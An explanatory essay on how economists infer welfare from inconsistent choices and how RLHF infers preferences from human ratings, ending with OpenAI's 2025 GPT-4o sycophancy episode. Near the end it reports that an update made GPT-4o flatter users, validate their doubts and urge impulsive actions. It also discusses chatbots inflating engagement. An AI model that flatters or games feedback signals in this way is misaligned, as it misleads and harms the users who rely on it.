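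Analysts can at least show how much depends on which choices they count. Suppose Leo would sign a form at home banning himself from the casino, but would refuse to sign it at the door. If analysts count both choices, they can't rank him as better or worse off with the ban. If they count only the choice he makes at home, he is better off with it.

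## Do people have true preferences behind their mistakes?

An analyst who counts the choice Leo makes at home but ignores the one he makes at the casino door has to justify favoring the first. She could argue that Leo wants the ban all along and that the casino's lights stop him from acting on that preference. If so, Leo has a consistent preference behind his inconsistent choices, and she could try to recover it.

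When someone's choices break the usual rules of rational choice, many behavioural economists treat those choices as mistakes. They then reconstruct the preferences the person would have had without errors of reasoning, and use those preferences to judge the person's welfare. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this method preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

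Sometimes people's true preferences are easy to identify. Rival energy companies sell households the same product at different prices, and when the tariffs are complicated, many households fail to choose the cheapest. Everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so a choice was a mistake if another tariff would have led to a lower bill.

In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who already had the mug and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Being handed a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the results don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

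### The cafeteria

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* (2008), made a cafeteria the best-known example of the problem. Its customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director knows this, and she has to put something in the most prominent place. She can't give customers what they would choose by themselves, because their choice depends on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should use the arrangement she thinks will make customers best off, and that she has no coherent way to avoid paternalism.

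Thaler and Sunstein soften this by adding that the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". But if customers judge whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front to be better, the director needs to know which judgement to use. Thaler and Sunstein come closest to an answer when they describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. By this standard, the director should work out what each customer would choose under those conditions.

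This helps her only if the answer is the same for every arrangement of the food. If perfectly attentive and informed customers also took whatever was at the front, she still wouldn't know which arrangement to choose. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume the answer doesn't depend on the arrangement, but never defend that assumption.

### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences treat each person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences and reasons without error, while the shell is the source of poor information, miscalculation and giving in to temptation. The economist's task is to work out what the inner agent prefers despite these errors.

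No economist believes this literally. But purification requires people to have some capacity to form preferences that don't vary with irrelevant circumstances, and Infante and colleagues object that there is no psychological account of this capacity. Psychologists can explain that cake sells better when it is displayed prominently because people notice it more and so give its taste more weight in their decision. The same explanation applies to customers who take the fruit when it is at the front, and calling one of these patterns of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

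Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. They say slow thinking evolved later and mostly helps when fast thinking runs into difficulty, so it may not be able to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's main argument concerns a customer called Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front. They imagine a second customer, SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he also needs to know how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth, and nothing in economics or psychology shows that there must be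 a single correct answer. Even Hausman, who regards preferences as judgements based on reasons, accepts that sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options.

If SuperReasoner can't rank the cake and the fruit, he will still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, as Joe does. He breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it. If he instead settled the matter once and stuck to the decision, as some might insist a fully rational person would, he would be inventing a preference. The director has no way to discover what preference an imaginary person would invent, and no reason to impose it on Joe.

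The argument shows that inconsistency alone is not evidence of a mistake, but a choice can still be mistaken for other reasons. If Joe is allergic to nuts and hasn't noticed that the cake contains them, SuperReasoner will notice and decline the cake wherever it is placed.

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden paraphrases Sunstein as replying that people are so obviously making errors that nobody needs a definition of error. That reply is fair for the nuts and the energy bills, but much less convincing for the cafeteria.

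### Savage corrects himself

The statistician Leonard Savage once described how he corrected his own preferences among four gambles, set out here as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

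Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. These preferences contradicted his own theory of rational choice. In each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first 11 tickets should matter. On those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4.

Once he had laid out the gambles like this, Savage asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt he had corrected an error. But he could have satisfied his theory just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He settled the conflict by relying on a third choice he felt surer about. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they also see no reason to think his reflections led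 him to the only correct answer, let alone one that was already present in everyone else who makes his original choices.

Other researchers have proposed making such corrections by formula. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey to go on. The doctor would estimate how much the patient overweighted some probabilities and exaggerated losses in those answers, then calculate what the patient would have chosen without these distortions.

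Infante and colleagues object that people who make Savage's original choices know the probabilities, because the question includes them. These people only behave as if they had false beliefs, so it is unclear what the formula corrects. Infante and colleagues would accept the same calculation if the doctor described it more modestly, as "regularisation". An economist whose model allows each worker one home has to pick an address for someone who has two, but she doesn't claim to have found where that person really lives. Similarly, the doctor has to choose a treatment and may reasonably use the formula, as long as nobody presents the result as what the patient truly wanted.

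### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents, but denies that purification needs them. He asks us to suppose that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that Joe prefers the fruit. He also suggests that economists could find out what people prefer by presenting the options without bias.

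In their rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that anyone can identify an unbiased presentation. For some pairs of options, people pick one when asked to choose but put a higher price on the other when asked to value each separately, and neither question is obviously the biased one.

They add that Joe cares about his health but also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people shouldn't always be slaves to their resolutions. When he is hungry and the cake is in front of him, he chooses the cake. Later, looking at his waistline in the mirror, he deeply regrets it. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for the cake, he might have stood at the counter regretting that he had to eat the fruit. Hausman's argument works only if Joe's judgement at the mirror has more authority than his judgement at the counter. Asking Joe which judgement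 reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when we ask.

This shows that regret at one moment is not enough to identify a mistake, but it can still be evidence of one. If Joe regretted the cake in every situation, including the next time he stood hungry at the counter, and never regretted the fruit, Hausman's conclusion would be hard to reject.

### Consistency without an inner agent

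A later defence of Hausman distinguishes reasoning well from having consistent attitudes. A person can have consistent attitudes without reasoning their way to them, for instance because a friend pointed out a conflict. We can therefore define Joe's purified preferences as those he would have if his attitudes were all consistent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones.

Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is up to him. If he still intends to take the cake, his attitudes conflict. Replacing that one intention with an intention to take the fruit removes the conflict, so his purified preference is for the fruit. We can conclude this without assuming that a hidden part of Joe already preferred the fruit.

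This answers the charge that purification depends on imaginary psychology, but it leaves two difficulties. First, the real Joe doesn't have these consistent preferences, so it is unclear why satisfying them would be good for him. Defenders can reply that preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person, and that consistent ones are better evidence. But they then need an idea of what is good for people that doesn't depend on preferences, which many economists had hoped to avoid.

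The second difficulty is that there may be several ways to make Joe consistent. He could give up the cake, or relax his intention and aim to eat healthily on most days. Unless one of these is clearly the smaller change, he has no unique purified preference, and the director still doesn't know where to put the food. If Joe only ever meant to eat healthily on most days, his attitudes did not conflict.

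Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. It responds to several objections, including the one about inner rational agents.

### Vague desires

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that economists who believe in true preferences face a dilemma. If these preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement. That may describe Leo, but it is implausible for someone who makes Savage's original choices. If true preferences are only those a person would have under ideal conditions, they may be a poor guide to what the actual person wants. For example, someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read or learn, but that would be a bad reason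 to stop an ignorant person from reading.

Thoma proposes looking at the desires on which people base their preferences, such as wanting food that is tasty and healthy. These desires are often too vague to determine one correct balance between them. In Thoma's example, someone using an office coffee machine chooses skimmed or full-fat milk depending on the machine's default setting or on a recent reminder to live healthily. Both choices are acceptable ways of weighing taste against health, so neither is a mistake. If the person always chooses either kind of milk over cream, the office should still buy milk rather than cream.

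This gives a reason to use the unambiguous choice relation, which ranks options only where choices agree, without assuming an inner agent. The relation still lets an analyst overrule choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Thoma leaves open whether that is acceptable. If we defer to people when they are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't also defer when they are wrong about how to get it.

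Sugden objects that even the underlying desires may change with the setting, since Joe may care more about health itself when he is looking in the mirror. Sugden also rejects Bernheim's reason for discarding the man's $12 valuation in the compound interest example, arguing that a growth rate and a final value are like two languages for describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. The first objection is serious, but the second seems to give the $12 valuation too much credit, because the final value of $24 is what the man will eventually spend.

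### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden instead proposes an opportunity criterion, under which having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not their preferences are stable. A cafeteria that sells cake and fruit is therefore better for Joe than one that sells only fruit, and nobody has to know what he prefers, predict what he will take, or approve of it.

Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. A larger pension is better than a smaller one, other things being equal, and a financial adviser can recommend the larger one without knowing how the client will want to spend the money at 70. The client might take a cruise round the world, pay for care after developing dementia, or leave the money to a home for stray dogs.

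Sugden addresses his advice to citizens rather than to a benevolent planner, and this limits which mistakes he would let a government correct. Most people admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably want a regulator to make the important clauses prominent. Sunstein supports fuel-economy standards for cars partly because buyers pay too little attention to running costs. Sugden asks whether the buyers believe that they do. If they don't, he thinks, the argument for the standards can't be addressed to them.

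However, this criterion leaves many decisions unsettled. Joe can buy the cake wherever it stands, so moving it doesn't change his opportunities, and the director can't use the criterion to decide how to arrange the food. She also can't use it to decide whether to replace the cake with ice cream, because neither menu contains everything on the other.

### Regretting an opportunity

Suppose Joe buys the cake at noon and regrets it that evening. On Sugden's view, Joe's regret doesn't show that he would have been better off if the cafeteria hadn't sold it. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, Sugden explains that a person regards the preferences they will act on in future as their own, even if they don't know what these will be and wouldn't want to have them now. Joe can therefore wish he had chosen differently and still be glad that he was free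 to choose.

Thoma's account also gives no special authority to Joe's preference in the evening. Unless Joe misunderstood something about the cake, he may have weighed health against pleasure in two acceptable ways. But Thoma would still rank the options on which his choices agree, and argues that Sugden's criticism of purification is no reason to stop. This seems right, because an analyst can deny that Joe has a hidden preference between cake and fruit and still rank both above a dish he never chooses.

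Leo's regret is harder for Sugden to accommodate, because Leo expects it. At home, he wants the casino to turn him away, so he is asking for fewer opportunities. The self-exclusion form gives him an extra option today, but using it removes his option to enter the casino tomorrow. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Schubert (2015) also objects that Sugden's standard assumes people who reject every kind of self-constraint, and doubts that such a person is a convincing model for everyone else.

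Sugden has since conceded that he says relatively little about people who recognise their own self-control problems, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common such people are. Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, cites an experiment that suggests they are fairly common. Participants planned how to divide some work, and 59 per cent bound themselves to the plan when they could do so for free.

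Dold and Rizzo, in *Taking psychology seriously*, call Sugden's approach a step in the right direction but argue that he takes too little from psychology. They want economists to consider people's sense of competence and control as well as their options. In their example, a hypermarket opens in a small German town. The residents might vote to keep their traditional shops and yet be unable to resist the hypermarket's range and low prices. Sugden replies that he is advising people as shoppers, and doesn't claim that what they want as shoppers has more authority than what they want as voters.

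### Letting people judge their own choices

Ferreira proposes asking people which of their past choices they stand by. A choice is "confirmed" if, at the time of the evaluation, the person would want to make it again in the same situation. An interviewer might ask, "would you want yourself to choose the same alternative again?" Benjamin and colleagues found that what people would want themselves to choose sometimes differs from what they say they *would* choose.

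Ferreira compares this rule with two others. The table shows how all three apply to Anna, who orders fruit the day before but takes cake on the spot, if she later says she would want to take the cake in both situations.

| Which choices count | Result for Anna |
|---|---|
| All of them, but only where they agree | No ranking |
| Those she made after careful deliberation | Fruit is better, if ordering ahead makes her deliberate |
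| Those she would now want to repeat | Cake is better |

The third rule handles lasting changes of mind well. A diner who used to order pork chops, but now always orders a vegetable roast because he objects to animal suffering, would not confirm his earlier choices. The first rule leaves the two dishes unranked because he used to choose the pork. But deliberation isn't always a better guide. A traveller might think carefully, buy standard insurance and soon wish she had bought the premium policy. People also make many sensible choices out of habit, without deliberating.

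Sometimes people consistently do something they wish they didn't do. If a smoker says she wishes she didn't smoke, Ferreira would draw no conclusion about whether smoking or quitting is better for her. He would not ban cigarettes or assume that she benefits from them, but he would offer free consultations to smokers who want to quit.

Joe's choice of cake is a harder test for confirmation. If the interviewer asks him at the mirror, he won't confirm the choice, but at the counter he might. Ferreira accepts that such answers are fallible, and wants them to be honest, informed and unaffected by trivial changes of context. Joe's answers fail the last condition, so confirmation works best for people whose reconsidered views are stable.

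Another possibility is to let people decide whether to restrict their later choices. Joe might leave most of his money at home so that he can afford only the fruit, and Leo might sign the form. These decisions have real consequences, so they are probably more reliable than answers to a survey. But people make them before the temptation, whereas confirmation comes after the choice, so an analyst who always defers to them is again siding with the planner. Leo's signature would be stronger evidence if he were still glad of it a month later, after the casino had turned him away.

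### The analyst's own values

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026), two economists argue that analysts can't draw conclusions about welfare from inconsistent choices without relying on values of their own, and should state them. They distinguish three:

- **Normative individualism:** an option can be better for a person only if they would choose it in at least one setting, and it must be better if they choose it in every setting.
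- **Normative context-independence:** which option is better for a person doesn't depend on the setting.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** whatever a person chooses in a setting is better for them in that setting.

If Joe always took the fruit, all three values would lead to the same answer, so traditional economists never had to choose between them. When his choice depends on the display, the second and third conflict. Context-independence requires one food to be better for him wherever it is placed, while consumer sovereignty makes whichever food is at the front better, because he chooses it. Economists who purify preferences keep context-independence, and Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find that Kahneman's experienced utility satisfies neither, and doubt that it respects even the first value, because researchers rather than the person decide how to add up the moments.

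They would keep the first value and put more effort into defining error. They propose deferring to a choice only if the person knows about any irrelevant influences on it, a standard they call consumer autonomy. In their example, a politician gets supporters to make him more visible on social media, and this sways a voter who doesn't realise it. The voter's choice fails the test, but Joe's passes if he knows that the display affects him.

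Knowing about an influence can't be enough, since Leo knows what the casino's lights do to him. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev therefore add that the person must accept the influence. Leo would probably reject it at home and might accept it at the casino door, so an analyst still has to decide when to ask him.

### Who has the last word on Joe's cake?

| Judge | What decides whether the cake was good for Joe | Main difficulty |
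|---|---|---|
| The feeling self | How he felt while eating it and afterwards | He may care about things other than his feelings |
| The choosing self | What he chooses when he understands the options, or which choices he later confirms | He chooses the cake at some times and the fruit at others, and his second thoughts may vary too |
| The corrected self | What he would choose without errors, or with consistent attitudes | There may be more than one answer |
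| The person as holder of opportunities | Nobody needs to decide, as long as he could have had either | People like Leo sometimes want fewer options |

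## What does an AI learn from people's choices and ratings?

The cafeteria director has to put the food somewhere, even if nobody can tell her whether the cake or the fruit is better for Joe. Companies that build AI chatbots similarly have to decide how a chatbot should respond when it could answer a question in more than one way. They often decide by asking people which answer they prefer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI to produce answers that people rate more highly or choose over others.

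### From comparisons to a reward

Developers begin with a model that has already learned to continue text. In a passage that Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains that it first fine-tunes such a model on "ideal responses written by humans". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide RLHF itself into three steps:

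1. People called annotators compare two answers to the same question and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences by giving each answer a score.
3. They train the AI to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model.

The reward model can score answers that no person has seen, so a limited number of comparisons can guide a great deal of training.

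Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to plan her next week on safari. Answer A gives her a different outing every morning, while answer B takes her back to the same waterhole on four of the seven. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A, its score should be higher, and a formula determines by how much. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reports that almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

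P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Dividing the top and bottom by e<sup>r(A)</sup> shows that the probability depends only on the gap between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>).

Setting this equal to 0.7 gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90 per cent of annotators preferred A, the gap would be about 2.2, and if they split evenly, it would be zero. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual preferences as probable as possible. In practice, one network scores every answer, so it fits each pair only approximately.

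### What the scores leave out

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. But the scores contain less information than a measure of utility would. The formula gives the same prediction for scores of 0.85 and 0 as for scores of 100.85 and 100, so the scores lack the neutral point that total utility requires. The reward model might rank Ruth's two itineraries correctly without showing whether either would make a good holiday.

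The gap also measures how often people prefer A, which can differ from how much better A is for them. Suppose seven of ten travellers would be 1 unit better off with itinerary A than with B, and the other three would be 5 units worse off. If each picks the itinerary that suits them better, A wins 70 per cent of the comparisons, but giving A to everyone would lower their total utility by 8 units compared with B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a proof that developers can't tell from comparisons of two answers which kinds of annotator made them. Developers would need people to rank at least three answers.

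The same review points out that people's preferences are sometimes circular, like those of the man choosing between tea, coffee and juice. No set of scores can reproduce this. If 70 per cent of annotators preferred A to B, 70 per cent B to C and 70 per cent C to A, the best-fitting reward model would give all three the same score and predict an even split for each pair.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, compares the highest average utility that users could get from an AI with the average they get after RLHF. Earlier work had shown that the ratio of the first to the second could grow exponentially as people's choices become more sensitive to differences in utility. Oko and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers the AI tends to give before RLHF. Without the mismatch, the ratio grows only in proportion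 to that sensitivity, which is the best possible result up to a constant factor. This is reassuring about disagreement between users, but the proof assumes that each person's comparisons follow their own utility, so it doesn't cover people who misjudge what will be good for them.

### Which utility does each signal capture?

The reward is formally a decision utility because developers infer it from choices. But people can choose or rate at several points, and they know and feel different things at each. The table matches four common signals to the kinds of utility they most nearly capture. These matches are an interpretation of the definitions, not an established classification.

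| Signal | Ruth's case | Nearest kind of utility |
|---|---|---|
| A click or continued use | She keeps asking the chatbot for more outings | Decision utility |
| A comparison made before acting on the answer | She sees both itineraries and picks the fuller one | Predicted utility |
| A rating straight after a chat | She gives a thumbs-up as she closes the window | Remembered utility of the chat |
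| A rating weeks later | She rates the itinerary once she is home | Remembered utility of the holiday |

When Ruth compares the two itineraries, she is making a choice based on how she imagines the holiday. Paid annotators have to imagine it for someone they have never met. They also see the itineraries side by side, like the televisions in the shop, and judge all seven mornings at once. Either of these conditions can make A's variety look more valuable than it will seem to Ruth by Wednesday.

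A rating straight after the chat is good evidence if the user wanted the chat itself, such as a joke or some company, because most of the outcome is over by then. With an itinerary, most of the outcome is still to come. Ruth's later rating includes the outcome, but it depends on her memory, and she can't tell how much of a good week was due to the chatbot and how much to the weather. None of the four signals records instant utility, so a developer can't calculate the total utility of her week from any of them.

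### The host who refills the crisps

Continued use is the easiest signal to collect, since people produce it without answering any questions. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a party to show how it can mislead. A guest finishes a bowl of crisps almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, despite having hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

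Like the host, the online platform in their model means well. It aims only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has two parts. The reflective part decides whether to visit and when it has had enough. The impulsive part reacts to whatever is on the screen. If it likes an item, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective part can consider leaving.

The model has four quantities. Each item has an average value v to the reflective part while it is still interested, and spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, the reflective part wants to continue with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive part likes any given item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". Once the reflective part has had enough, the impulsive part keeps the user there for another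 p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these wastes time worth W. This gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, the reflective part stays away. In the table below, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items. In the third column, v is always 3. In the last column, more tempting items are also somewhat more valuable, with v = 3 + p.

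| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Value if v = 3 | Value if v = 3 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (stays away) | 0 (stays away) |

In the third column, the platform sees users stay longer and longer until they suddenly quit, and each increase in visit length makes them worse off. In the last column, some extra moreishness benefits the user, but too much does harm. Use and value can also rise together throughout. If p is 0 and better content raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, the user views ten items instead of five and gets a value of 20 instead of 10. The platform can't distinguish these cases by visit length alone.

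Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most-used content isn't the most valuable, it is more moreish than the most valuable content, or it holds the reflective part's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. An example of the second is a series of long instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot could do the same by spreading Ruth's itinerary over twenty messages. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising use works nearly as well as maximising value. On a poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most-watched calculus tutorial may well be the best one, while clickbait gets many views despite having little value.

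A platform can find out which situation it is in by asking some users how worthwhile their visit was. If their ratings rise with the length of the visit up to a point and then fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a small sample may be enough to show whether the clicks are a good guide. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) and *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) conclude more broadly that designers need psychology to infer what people want from what they do.

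The model assumes that the reflective part's preferences are the user's real ones. Economists make the same assumption when they treat Anna's present bias as an error, and the same objection applies. The assumption seems right for Leo, who would like to be kept out of the casino. It is less obviously right for someone who meant to read for ten minutes, stayed for an hour and enjoyed it.

### Past choices or written instructions?

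A user could also tell the AI what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether this works better than showing the AI the person's past choices. Each of the 267 participants picked one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. The AI's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions. They then made 13 more similar choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the AI.

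| What the AI knew about the person | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote after seeing the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Just two past choices predicted as well as the written instructions, as long as the choices came from the harder questions. The third row suggests that people's preferences can be put into words, but that people find this hard. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546.

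Results varied widely around the average. Past choices worked better than instructions for 46 per cent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Participants were poor at judging which worked better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent handed their decisions to the better-informed AI, which is not significantly better than chance.

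This experiment measured how well an AI predicts further choices, not whether people enjoyed the results or were better off for them. An AI can predict choices accurately even when they don't make people happier or better off. Past choices had their biggest advantage among people who chose inconsistently in the way Savage did before he corrected himself. An AI that had seen only Savage's first answers would have repeated what he regarded as an error. He would have approved of what an AI did if it had read his theory of rational choice, though it would have predicted those answers badly. An AI that learned from Leo's past choices would book him a taxi to the casino, while one that followed the instructions he wrote at home would not. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that cases like present bias make it unclear which choices an AI should match.

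### What are people comparing?

People who compare two options carefully may still be judging something other than what the developers assume. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), using a game in which a delivery van gains or loses money as it crosses a grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. After learning the rules, 50 people compared pairs of short clips of the van and gave 1,812 usable preferences.

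Most research on RLHF had assumed that people comparing two clips prefer the one with the higher sum of rewards. This treats a comparison much like a report of total utility, with the clip as the episode. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead respond to regret, meaning how far the moves in a clip fall short of the best ones available. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows the car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened in it, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

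Regret predicted people's preferences slightly better than summed reward did. On the researchers' measure, the regret model gave people's choices a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for summed reward and 50 per cent for guessing. Both models left much of what people chose unexplained. With enough comparisons, both also led to nearly perfect driving in this game, so assuming the wrong model matters most when data are scarce.

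Developers could also try to change how people compare options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with similar games.

| Change | Moved people towards summed reward? | Moved people towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's sum or regret on screen | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to work it out | Yes | Yes |
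| Training them in one game, then testing them in another | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

In the last of these, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten, so small samples may partly explain the failures. In another game, which involved chance, a reworded question significantly moved people towards the regret model when the researchers were aiming for a different one.

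These results apply more directly to an AI that acts over many steps than to today's typical comparison of two single answers, where the models largely make the same predictions. But they fit Levine and colleagues' finding that people forecasting happiness answer the question they think they have heard. An annotator might well choose differently if asked which itinerary Ruth will be glad of afterwards instead of which one is better. The games also had a known score that the researchers could hold fixed while they changed the question. A holiday has no such score, so it would be hard to tell whether a new question had made people report their preferences more accurately or had changed those preferences.

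### Ratings that contradict each other

Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where an annotator had rated the same thing more than once. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, annotators rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. In 29 per cent of cases where two requests meant the same thing in different words, their ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another wording of the same request.

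The annotators' errors didn't cancel out the way random errors tend to when developers average many ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated the requests about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. An annotator who gives almost everything 100 will be very consistent and will raise the average without having thought harder than anyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. A developer who drops inconsistent annotators is deciding which choices count, as Bernheim's analyst does, and needs a better reason than the inconsistency itself. There is a better reason in the case of the two reactor requests, because the annotator who gave 0 had probably misunderstood the technical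 wording. Another annotator gave two different ratings to a chatbot's neutral answer about a controversial celebrity. That annotator may have weighed fairness against frankness differently each time, and neither rating is necessarily wrong.

### Mixing ratings, principles and automatic checks

Lambert explains that developers use human preferences mainly where there is no correct answer, such as in choosing the better of two poems. Where a program can check the answer, they can do without annotators. In mathematics, a program can rank a correct solution above an incorrect one. If a user asks for a description of the ocean in lower-case letters only, a few lines of code can find any capitals. In these narrow areas, automatic comparisons sometimes work better than judgements of quality.

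AI models can also learn from written principles. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, an AI judges answers against a list of principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ones. Ellis and Huang suggest that this may explain a difference they found between Anthropic's Claude and GPT-5.4. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent. This explanation is only a guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. People still have to use their judgement to write the principles and decide what counts as following them.

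Developers who combine these signals must decide how much weight to give each one, and a small change can greatly affect the model's behavior. An April 2025 update caused GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

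Suppose a frank answer scores 6 on the main reward and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 4 and 8. If the main reward has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 5.6 to 4.8. If it has 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 5.6 to 5.2, although the scores on each measure are unchanged.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the terms of the table above, it had given too much weight to the remembered utility of a chat that had just ended. But outsiders can rarely check this kind of diagnosis. Lambert notes that companies seldom publish their preference data or how they collected it, so nobody else can trace a model's behaviour back to the instructions its annotators received.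 A user who finds a chatbot too flattering can't tell whether the annotators liked flattery or the developers gave a thumbs-up too much weight.

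## Do people's immediate ratings of AI match how they fare later?

Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o to everyone, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users. According to the company's longer account of the episode, it tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the model. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's tests before launch measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

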